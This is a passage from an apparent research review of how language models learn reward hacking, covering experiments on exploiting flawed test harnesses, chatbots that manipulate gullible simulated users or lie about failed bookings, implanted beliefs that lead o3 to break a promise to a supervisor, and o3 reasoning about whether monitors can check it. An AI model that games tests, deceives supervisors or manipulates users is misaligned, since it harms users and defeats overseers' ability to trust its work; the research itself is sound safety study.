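Part of the pattern may arise because the "under 5 per cent" band covers checkpoints with very different rates of hacking. If selection doubles the odds of a hack every five steps, then in 20 steps a model that hacks 0.1 per cent of the time will reach 1.6 per cent, and one that hacks 4 per cent of the time will reach 40 per cent. Both start in the same band, so the score might only be identifying the model that already hacks slightly more. But the 15–30 per cent band is too narrow for this to explain why hacking stayed at 25 per cent in models with low scores and reached 63 per cent in models with high ones. The score therefore seems to provide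 information beyond the current rate of hacking.

However, a score can forecast hacking without measuring its cause. High-scoring checkpoints probably come later in training, so they have had more practice at everything the flawed reward encourages. Beigi and colleagues compare the score only with the current rate of hacking as a predictor. Developers with access to complete tests would have had another warning, because the pass rate on those tests started falling about 60 steps before sustained hacking began.

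Results from models of other sizes and families give a rough idea of whether a model can hack without the ability. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder had a combined score of 0.10 and hacked 8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.62 and 48 per cent for the 7-billion version. No model with a low score hacked heavily, but a model as small as the 1.5-billion version may also struggle to write a working exploit. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in this comparison, 0.82, and also hacked 48 per cent of the time. That was less than the other instruction-tuned models, so a high score alone does not determine how much a model hacks.

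### Changing the reward while training continues

Around step 180, when the hacking rate was 40 per cent, the researchers made several copies of the model and kept training each one with a different reward. They didn't tell the copies about the change.

In three copies, Beigi and colleagues closed two of the flaws and left one open. Within 60 steps, between 49 and 61 per cent of the programs exploited the open flaw, and few used the closed ones. The model's answers about the open flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit that flaw more often. The researchers describe the ability as retargeting itself towards whatever gap still earns reward.

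This resembles the changed-evaluator test, but because training continued, selection can shift the programs towards the flaw that is still open. Suppose that 10 per cent of the programs already use the open flaw and always pass, and that the rest pass half the time. The odds that a program uses the open flaw then double with each round of selection, and after four rounds 64 per cent of the programs use it. This calculation doesn't require the model to notice that the other flaws have closed.

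Another copy received the correct reward, based on the complete tests. Its hacking fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, while the combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers switched this copy back to the flawed harness. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 to appear the first time.

They conclude that the correct reward suppressed the use of the ability but left the ability in place. That is plausible, since rewarding honest programs doesn't require a model to forget how dishonest ones work. But the quick return of hacking doesn't show that the model used the ability, because leftover hacking could explain much of the difference in speed. For the hacking rate to rise from 3 to 25 per cent, the odds of a hack have to double about three and a half times. If hacks had made up one program in 10,000 at the start of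 training, reaching 25 per cent the first time would have taken nearly twelve doublings. A fairer comparison would start from a model that hacks 3 per cent of the time but can't explain exploits.

Random rewards instead lowered the combined score from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, which the researchers treat as the level of an honest model, and reduced hacking to between 4 and 7 per cent. They infer that the ability lasts only under a consistent reward. But random rewards also push a model in arbitrary directions, and may simply have made its answers less clear.

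### Removing the ability from the activations

None of these results shows whether the model uses its information about the tests when it writes programs. The activation experiment comes closer. For each ability, Beigi and colleagues averaged the activations before answers that had scored 4 or 5 at step 200, then subtracted the average before answers that had scored 0 or 1. The result is a direction in activation space. On new examples, these directions separated high-scoring answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. They did almost as well (0.81 to 0.86) on types of exploit that the researchers had left out when building them.

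The labels come from the model's own answers to the leading questions, so the directions share the weaknesses of those answers. The directions may track how readily the model will produce a detailed explanation, or whether the solution contains anything suspicious. Finding this information in the model's activations before it answers a question doesn't show that the information is there when nobody has asked.

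But removing all three directions while the model wrote programs lowered hacking by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, and adding them raised it. Accuracy on a coding test with no evaluator barely changed when they were removed, going from 61 to 59 per cent. Removing a direction associated with successful coding instead lowered accuracy to 44 per cent, so the drop in hacking was probably not just a result of general damage to the model.

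The lost hacks did not become honest solutions. Ordinary failures increased, and fewer programs passed the flawed harness but only part of the complete one. Beigi and colleagues say the result shows involvement in behaviour that depends on the evaluator, but isn't a clean remedy.

The drop in partly correct programs after removing the directions suggests that the directions represent more than exploit code, since these programs contain no exploit. Like hacks, these programs satisfy the weak tests better than the full ones. The model may be using some information about what the tests accept, which would be prediction in use, the last of the four states from the first section. It may instead have a looser collection of habits for passing tests.

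Beigi and colleagues' directions could include a general inclination towards trickery as well as predictions about an evaluator, since hacking can apparently depend on both. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave another model, Qwen3.5-27B, coding tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that no honest program could pass. They built a direction from the difference between reasoning in which the model decided to hack and reasoning in which it declined. Limiting how far activations could move along that direction reduced hacking and did little harm to the model's other abilities, and directions from coding tasks also worked on tasks in ordinary language. When they translated the direction into words, the results included "trick" and "disguised", and nothing obviously about tests or graders.

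Together, their experiments make it fairly likely that by step 200 the model's hacking depended partly on information related to its evaluator. They are much weaker evidence that this information started the hacking. The early hacks fit selection better, and the researchers did not suppress the directions throughout training to see whether hacking would still emerge. Much of the early rise in the scores may only show that the model had become easier to question about exploits.

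### Telling the model about the flaws

In some of the best-known experiments with flawed tests, researchers told the models about the flaws instead of leaving them to find the flaws themselves. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told models about exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic document finetuning, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to hack, then also behaved badly in settings unrelated to coding, for example by sabotaging work and pretending to share their trainers' aims. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute followed this up outside Anthropic's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

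Telling the model about the flaws is a sensible shortcut for studying what hacking leads to, but it can't show that the model would have learned about them on its own. Beigi and colleagues did not tell their model about the flaws and found a similar link. Across checkpoints, their combined score predicted 77 per cent of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, although both quantities rise during training.

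Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, told four open models about the same three kinds of flaw, either in the prompt or through training. In the first setting, the prompt described the flaws and added one of several comments, ranging from a request to exploit them to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. In the second, the researchers trained the models on about 47,000 invented documents that described the exploits and called them misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training and a prompt that didn't mention hacking.

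When the prompt described the tests' flaws, almost every program that passed was a hack, and the pass rate on a strict set of tests stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it somewhat, but did not prevent it. With both the documents and the reward training, hacking emerged in all four models. Models that had only one of the two rarely passed even the flawed tests.

| | What the model was told | Result of training on the flawed tests |
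|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, prompts | The flaws, in the prompt | Nearly all passing programs are hacks |
| Hu and colleagues, documents | The flaws, in earlier training | Hacking emerges in all four models |
| Hu and colleagues, control | Nothing | Programs rarely pass at all |
| Beigi and colleagues | Nothing | About 65% of programs are hacks |

The last two rows seem to conflict, especially as both studies used a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and problems from the same collection. But Hu and colleagues kept only the hard problems and gave the main reward only to programs that passed every test, whereas Beigi and colleagues gave partial credit. In the document experiments, Hu and colleagues also started with the raw pretrained model and left conversations that mentioned the exploits out of its instruction training, while Beigi and colleagues started with Alibaba's instruction-tuned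 version. Neither study varied these choices, so it is unclear which ones matter.

Differences in how often the model tries an exploit at the start could be enough. Hu and colleagues' document runs lasted 500 steps with a batch size of 64. If the batch size counts programs, a run samples 32,000 of them, and an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 programs has only a 27 per cent chance of appearing. If the batch size counts problems, with 32 programs for each, a run samples about a million programs, and we would expect about ten such exploits. Documents about the exploits would make them much more common from the start, as the sampling argument in the theory section implies for information of any kind. But this information can be very simple, because a model can try a trick it has read about just by remembering it, without predicting what its evaluator will miss.

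The distinction between models that were told about the exploits and models that weren't is therefore less sharp than it looks. Any model that has read a lot of code has also read about how test software works. Hu and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen model multiple-choice questions about the exploits, and it recognised them as reward hacks even before the reward training. Beigi and colleagues' model may have remembered the exploits too. One appeared as early as step 40, which suggests that the model didn't have to search for long.

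Something similar may happen outside programming. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that reward training led models to find regulatory loopholes that institutions have since closed, even though the models were not told to look for them. The models could have read about these loopholes, but during training they also found some that go beyond the historical record.

### Reasoning that calls a hack legitimate

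Hu and colleagues' results also complicate the evidence from step 40 in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, where the model's reasoning mostly called hacks correct. After training under the strictest prohibition, the smaller Qwen model still classified the exploits as reward hacks when asked about programs in general, but when asked about its own program, it often said the exploit was there to prevent reward hacking. So a model can have the information that something is a hack and still describe its own use of it as legitimate. Beigi and colleagues' model may have done the same, in which case its early hacks were not innocent mistakes.

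But Hu and colleagues' model had worked under a prompt that named and condemned the exploits, so it had a prohibition to explain away. The model at step 40 had seen no such prompt, and error is the simpler explanation in its case.

A trained model's reasoning may also have little connection to its program. In the document experiments, a language-model judge found that when Gemma 3 12B's programs used an exploit, its reasoning never mentioned it. The same was true of more than 99 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's hacks. The reward only required reasoning in the right format, so a model could earn it by writing an ordinary-sounding plan and then a program that ignored the plan. Because the reward did not favour reasoning that matched the program, the mismatch is not necessarily concealment, though it looks like it.

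### Learning an exploit from another model's code

Hu and colleagues also tested whether an exploit could be passed to a model that had not been trained on the flawed tests. They showed the model several programs that a hacking model had written for other problems, described them as solutions that had passed the automated grader, and gave it a new problem. When shown five programs from the Qwen model that mostly changed how the harness reported results, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a hack 73.6 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, and GPT-5.5 0.2 per cent.

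The receiving models had earned no reward for these exploits, so selection on the flawed tests can't explain the result. Either they understood what the code did to the tests, or they copied it because it came from programs that had passed. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was much lower, at 15.2 per cent, when the example programs ended the test run early instead of changing the test reports. Hu and colleagues suggest that a file that changes the test reports looks like reusable test infrastructure, while a command that ends the run looks unrelated to the problem. If so, some of the models that copied the file may have mistaken it for part of the normal set-up.

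## Experiments that change the rater or the model's beliefs about the evaluator

Observing a model that has worked for only one evaluator provides little evidence of whether it would behave differently for another. Beigi and colleagues changed their test harness partway through training, but they kept training on the new one, so selection could have produced the shift in the model's behavior. Other researchers have trained a model on evaluators with different weaknesses to see whether it treats them differently, or have kept the evaluator the same and changed what the model believes about it.

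### Users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that rarely encouraged anything harmful. In each round of training, the model replied to the simulated users, and another language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 as those users would. The researchers then reinforced the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and trained against the lowest-rated sixteenth.

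In one setting the chatbot worked for a therapy app. It saw notes about a user, then a message from that user, who was tempted to gamble, drink, steal or do something else harmful. Some users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could earn high ratings by encouraging them. The notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same as the original model on public benchmarks of sycophancy and toxic language, probably because few benchmark prompts look like messages from gameable users.

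Targeting so small a group requires good information. Suppose that gameable users rate encouragement five points above honest advice, and other users rate it five points below. Encouragement then gets a higher expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 1 user in 50 is gameable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest to justify encouragement. Notes written to signal gullibility can easily be that informative, but a vague impression of neediness would not be.

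### Vulnerability or a favourite colour

The chatbot might have a representation of vulnerability, or it might have learned a separate response to each kind of note. Williams and colleagues worried that "gullible" was too close in meaning to "gameable", so they tried other ways of marking the two groups, which were equal in size.

In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, shown by details such as red football boots for a gameable user or a blue stress ball for another. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. Pretraining could hardly have taught it that people who like red are easily led, so it must have learned the connection from the ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that learning from notes about gullibility may be slower because they make the original model more careful with that user, so it tries harmful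 replies less often.

This is the "quick check" example from the theory section, with a colour in place of the label. Selection can produce targeted manipulation from a cue that has nothing to do with vulnerability. But when the notes did describe vulnerability, the chatbot may have used a concept of it, drawing on what it knew about gullible people as well as on the ratings. Testing it with conflicting cues would help to settle this, as it would for the labels. For example, a chatbot that had only learned a response to red would still encourage a user who wore red but was plainly sceptical and independent.

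Another version of the experiment comes closer to showing prediction. The notes and opening messages were identical for both groups, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It gave harmful advice in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. It had evidently learned to infer the type of user from the conversation, though not very accurately. But a user's reply to the first message is a strong cue, because someone who welcomes a little encouragement has already shown how they will respond to more. It would be better evidence of a representation if the chatbot had chosen its first message to find out which kind of user it was talking to.

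### The chatbot's reasons

To see how a chatbot trained with users of whom 10 per cent were gameable explained its replies, Williams and colleagues gave it a private scratchpad and told it to keep asking itself why it wanted to reply as it did. Milder instructions had produced only vague reasoning. The chatbot had not used a scratchpad in training, so no reward had shaped what it wrote there.

The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when it planned to manipulate the user. In rare cases it wrote openly about exploiting the user's vulnerabilities. In one extreme test, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill this user, and the chatbot advised against the drug in one of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it misread the notes as saying that he would die *without* the drug.

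Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because the chatbot seems to construct reasons for whatever training rewarded. The chatbot often mentioned the user's dependence on its advice in its scratchpad, so it had that information when it answered, but this doesn't show that the information caused the answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. The scratchpads resemble the reasoning of Beigi and colleagues' model at step 40, when it called its first hacks correct solutions.

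### A blind spot that every user shared

The therapy users could all check the same things but differed in what they liked. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

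The booking chatbot is a language-model version of the software assistant from the theory section. GPT-4o-mini then acted as a judge, discarding conversations it found harmful before training. The judge could see the booking error, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception. With this judge, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from booking instead, which the judge often failed to recognise as harmful. Selection can explain this change, because once the judge had removed the lies, discouraging the user was the best-rated kind of reply left.

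None of the users could see the error, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot used that fact. As with the shopping assistant, it would help to stop training and then tell the chatbot that a particular user can see the hidden messages.

A chatbot that Williams and colleagues had trained only to advise users on risky decisions also lied consistently about bookings, so some of what it learned was certainly general. It could have inferred that these users couldn't see the booking errors, or it could have picked up a broad habit of telling people what they want to hear.

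The ability to target individuals matters less in standard RLHF, because a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer. As Williams and colleagues point out, it can then exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Raters who talk with the model before judging it are an exception, because they reveal something about themselves in the conversation.

### Changing beliefs with invented documents

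Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) changes what a model believes without rewarding anything it does, so selection does not confound the comparison. Researchers write a description of a world in which some claim is true. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and expands them into thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos, textbooks and forum threads. The model under study then trains on these documents by predicting the next word, as it did in pretraining.

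Højmark and colleagues report that in earlier tests by Stewart Slocum and others, models applied beliefs implanted this way to indirectly related tasks and kept them under hostile questioning. The models' internal representations of the implanted claims were also similar to those of real facts.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They built a model with a secret aim and asked teams of auditors to find it. To build the model, they first taught it about errors in reward models, which give high scores to some features for no good reason. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and tested it on the rest. The model also exploited errors that it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

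This experiment tests whether a model can exploit a flaw that training never rewarded it for exploiting, as described in the theory section, and the model did so. Selection can't have reinforced the held-back behaviours, so the model must have used information from the documents. But the researchers supplied that information and trained the model to act on information of that kind, so the result doesn't show that a model would acquire it, or need it, in ordinary training.

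The model also may not have been thinking about an evaluator. It could have learned to do whatever was on a list it had read, whoever the list was about. Researchers could test this by teaching the model that reward models had stopped favouring one of the behaviours and seeing whether it dropped that one. Højmark and colleagues made a roughly similar comparison, using documents with opposite content for two copies of the same model.

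### Why one implanted belief is ambiguous

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They chose three matters of Python style with no right answer, so that the grader's preference would be the only reason to switch:

- building a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension, or with an ordinary loop
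- double or single quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop

Højmark and colleagues ran into belief transfer when they first tried documents about one party at a time. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European Union regulation favouring list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law and started using comprehensions. Every model they tested shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the shift did not indicate whom the model was trying to please. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, they add that reading thousands of documents about comprehensions might make a model use them just because they come to mind.

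Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was no better. One model treated such a statement as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another followed the users' preference because it thought graders would reward this, which made it look like a model that cared about users.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore make the grader's preferences conflict with users' preferences. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other copy reads the reverse. To please users, each copy has to go against the grader. Both copies read the same amount about comprehensions and loops, so any effect of familiarity should largely cancel when the two are compared.

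Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of programs that have feature f when the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers its opposite, and let R(G_¬f, D_f) be the share when the preferences are swapped. The rate gap is the first share minus the second. For most comparisons the researchers use the log-odds gap,

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

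Suppose each copy writes 300 programs, and 240 use comprehensions when the grader prefers them, compared with 90 when the users do. The rate gap is 80 − 30 = 50 points. For the log-odds gap, the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that a share of 0 or 100 per cent doesn't produce an infinite value. The odds are then 241 to 61 and 91 to 211, the logits are 1.37 and −0.84, and the gap is about 2.2. This means the odds of a comprehension are about nine times as high when the grader prefers them as when the users do.

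Log-odds make features with different starting rates easier to compare. A rise from 50 to 59 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.4, but a rise from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies them by 11, because a model that already uses a feature most of the time has little room to use it more. A gap of zero could mean either that the model ignores both parties or that both influence it equally.

The researchers trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, half for each of two parties and with matching lengths. The parties were drawn from the grader, users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and the EU, a control that should matter little to a programmer's assistant. To see how much chance affects the outcome, the researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of documents, using an earlier version of the recipe. The rates of comprehensions stayed within 4 to 6 points of one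 another, but any two samples shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

### Models built to please one party

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a chosen party, because no one knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, act on behalf of the grader, users or the leadership in tasks where the three wanted different things. They kept the attempts that served the chosen party, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing that party seemed to be the model's own aim, and trained a copy of the model on the edited attempts.

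On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, with the grader set against users, the grader-pleasing model had a rate gap of 81 points on comprehensions. The method did less well with the user-pleasing model on three other sets of tasks, where that model still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to the original gpt-oss-120b already favouring the grader and to weak training of the user-pleasing model, which had nonetheless moved towards users on all four sets compared with the original.

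That explanation is reasonable, but it makes a model's absolute gap hard to interpret. If a model built to please users can appear to favour the grader, an ordinary model might too. Comparisons between two versions of the same model, tested with the same documents, are safer.

### Following the grader during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues made such comparisons on four checkpoints of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each combination of party pair, style feature and direction of preference had its own copy of the model, for a total of 36 copies per checkpoint. The copies then wrote code for 14 sets of tasks.

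On average, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Given the data, the probability that the average gap between the grader and the other party had grown from the earliest to the latest checkpoint was above 0.999 for users, the leadership and the EU alike. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, although the gap between users and the EU probably grew too (0.98). The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on ordinary programming exercises in which the model used tools. On tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

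The later checkpoints might simply have been better at remembering the documents. All four answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but the later ones mentioned the beliefs more often while working. In the ten task sets added for o3, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the implanted preferences rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the answers that recalled the preferences correctly, and the grader's average lead still grew. But that filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of the ten sets, and none on several. Better recall probably explains part of the growth in the lead, and the rest is hard to measure.

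### Breaking a promise for the grader

In the honesty experiment, one copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other copy read the reverse. Each then faced a coding task it could complete only with a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Rate gap | Log-odds gap |
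|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the rounded percentages. When the grader was supposed to want the task finished, the odds of a broken promise were nearly 70 times as high in the late checkpoint and about twice as high in the early one. A second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify an airline's safety reports, showed the same pattern.

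The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading documents about a grader that rewards finished tasks as it had before reading any. Only the documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed its behaviour. It may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded finished tasks, which it could sensibly have learned from training on coding tasks. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting point, so they also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general.

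This is the clearest case so far of a model acting on a prediction. Whether each copy kept its promise depended on what it had read about the grader. Neither set of documents rewarded the model for keeping or breaking a promise, so selection can't explain the large difference between the two copies.

But the model deceived the supervisor, not the grader. In the documents, the grader approved of finishing a task by covertly breaking a rule, so the model had no need to hide anything from it. In one run that the researchers picked out as an example, the model did use information about how the grader checks. It recalled that the leadership treated lying as a serious failure, then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model admitted that it couldn't do the task. So it made the promise and broke it, though a single selected transcript can't show how often this happens.

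### Models trained to hack their tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had separately trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured both models with the same documents. The documents didn't mention any exploits, so knowledge of particular exploits shouldn't have affected the outcome.

| Average rate gap in favour of the grader | Before reward-hacking training | After |
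|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are averages over the grader's three opponents, for one style feature, comprehensions, on short Python tasks. The largest possible gap is 100 points, so the trained gpt-oss-120b followed the grader almost every time. The gap also grew for the other two features and on most of the other tasks.

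Training that rewarded cheating on tests therefore made gpt-oss-120b far more responsive to a grader's wishes on a question of style unrelated to cheating. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't do this. The result supports Beigi and colleagues' view that training on flawed tests teaches a model something general about evaluators, although it doesn't show whether the hacking or the responsiveness came first. gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader by 33 points before Redwood's training.

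Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, is harder to interpret. It had also learned to hack, and after reading the documents it still edited test files in 13 per cent of attempts at a hackable task, while the original model never did. Yet it moved only 13 points towards the grader. This might mean that a model can hack with little regard for what graders want, as selection would allow. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader, which Kimi had no particular reason to regard as its own, so the method may have underestimated its responsiveness.

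### How often o3 wrote about its grader

Højmark and colleagues also counted how often o3's reasoning referred to its grader in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. In one, the user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Across these tests, the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. In at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model therefore aimed its action at the grader without writing about it. Counting what models write would miss those cases, which is one reason the researchers measured behaviour instead. The counts were also nearly the same for the two checkpoints, although the checkpoints responded very differently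 to the documents about honesty and reasoning about oversight in general grew during o3's training.

### Wanting and checking

The contrastive method measures how a model would act if it held a given belief about its grader, not what the model already believes about the evaluators it has worked for. A model could be highly responsive to graders but not know what its own grader misses, in which case its responsiveness wouldn't help it mislead that grader.

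Apart from the honesty experiment, the beliefs were also about style. A grader can easily see whether a program uses single quotation marks, so a model that follows the grader's preference is pleasing the grader rather than exploiting something the grader cannot check.

The same kind of documents could test whether a model's honesty depends on what its evaluator can verify. Both copies of the model would read that the grader and the users want accurate quotations and figures. The documents would differ only in who can check the quotations and who can check the figures.

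- In the first copy's documents, the grader can't compare quotations with their source but can recalculate figures. Users can look up quotations but can't recalculate figures.
- In the second copy's documents, the two abilities are swapped.

The researchers would then ask both copies for quotations from a text that doesn't contain them. An honest model would say it couldn't find any. The researchers would compare the share of each copy's answers that include an invented quotation. The log-odds gap is the logit of that share for the first copy minus the logit for the second. Hypothetical numbers illustrate what different models might do.

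| | Invents a quotation when only users can check | Invents a quotation when only the grader can check | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a fixed habit of inventing quotations | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Model that avoids being caught by the grader | 40% | 10% | +1.8 |
| Model that avoids being caught by users | 10% | 40% | −1.8 |
| Model that admits it has found nothing | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The documents contrast the grader with users for the same reason as in the experiments on style. If they said only that the grader didn't check quotations, the model might conclude that quotations weren't important to anyone and take less care over them. The source text should be short enough to read in full, so that a model couldn't miss a quotation just because it had put its effort elsewhere. Repeating the test with figures that the text doesn't contain should reverse the difference between the two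 copies. If one copy invented more quotations and more figures, its documents had probably just made it less careful.

To help answer whether a model needs such information, the researchers would have to run the test on the model before and after training it against a weak evaluator, and measure what share of its errors people accept each time. If people accepted a larger share after training but the gap stayed at zero, the model would have become more misleading without using any belief about what its evaluator could check. If the gap grew along with that share, it would suggest that such beliefs contributed, though the model might still have found its first successful errors by chance.

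A gap of zero would be convincing only if the test could have detected a positive one. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes answered direct questions about the documents correctly but didn't use the information in their work. They warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. Running the test on a model deliberately trained to invent evidence wherever a named checker couldn't look would show whether the documents were working. If the test found no gap in that model either, we couldn't conclude anything from finding none in an ordinary model.

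## Observations of frontier models in training and use

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, face many more kinds of evaluator than any experiment can include. Their developers and a few outside testers read what the models write during training and use, and sometimes decode their activations. These observations can show whether a model comes to reason about its evaluators when nobody has implanted a belief or planted a flaw. They are usually weaker evidence about causes than the experiments in the last section, because there is rarely a second version of the model to compare.

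### Asking what can be checked

In a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model asked to keep a company's logs would be metagaming if it reasoned about how someone would score them.

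A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and it can be wrong about its evaluator. For instance, it might correctly recognise that its behaviour is being tested but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. Metagaming shows that a model has guesses about its evaluator, but not that it knows what the evaluator misses.

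Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, and used a language model to search the chains of thought for metagaming. Metagaming became more common both in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in hard engineering tasks. The share of samples in which o3 explicitly said the scenario might be an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in the alignment tests, although OpenAI had not trained o3 on such tests. The share stayed at zero in the engineering tasks.

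Some of this reasoning was about what an evaluator could verify. In one test, the model answered a private survey that would help decide what powers it received later, then had to give a copy to a safety board that could refuse it upgrades. It reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, but then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions. In an impossible software task, it considered whether hidden tests would detect that it had got round the requirements. In another test, where the instructions prohibited using code for calculations, it first thought that nobody would know, then realised that a monitor could see the code it ran, and decided to obey. Such reasoning may therefore also keep a model honest.

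Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth in metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. When researchers asked o3 afterwards to tell real transcripts from tests, it hadn't become significantly better at this either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have made the model more inclined to think about evaluations without making it better at recognising them. If the same is true of what evaluators cannot check, a model could learn about it in pretraining, and reward training could just make the model bring it up more often.

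The reasoning also depended on the consequences of the score. In one version of a test, researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, and in another that a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. If the model had just been learning to discuss evaluation whenever a prompt mentioned it, the reasoning would probably have increased in both.

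### More reasoning about graders, few successful hacks

In the survey test, the share of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but ended about where it had started, even though the model reasoned much more about oversight and reward. The share rose in some other alignment tests and stayed high throughout in others. But across all the training environments, the observed rate of successful reward hacking remained very low. The model wrote more about how its graders might work but still rarely fooled them, so such reasoning isn't enough to mislead an evaluator. The model also needs a flaw it can exploit, the skill to exploit it and some reason to do so.

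The low rate is not conclusive, because researchers can only count the hacks they detect. Hacks would be hardest to detect if the model correctly predicted what nobody could check.

Safety training affected metagaming very differently across tests. These are the rates for o3 at the end of capabilities training and in the version OpenAI deployed.

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
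|---|---|---|
| Impossible software task | 62.1% → 58.3% | |
| Temptation to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Incentive to do badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The second row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons and stopped considering the grader. Or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader while still taking it into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell these apart.

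They also explain why safety training may leave metagaming in place. A model can pass such training by working out what the environment rewards, without considering what would benefit the user. If it guesses wrong and loses reward, a slightly different guess may be easier to learn than a different motive. Christiano and colleagues described the same difficulty for reporters, since training on judgements can't separate two kinds of model that give the same answers.

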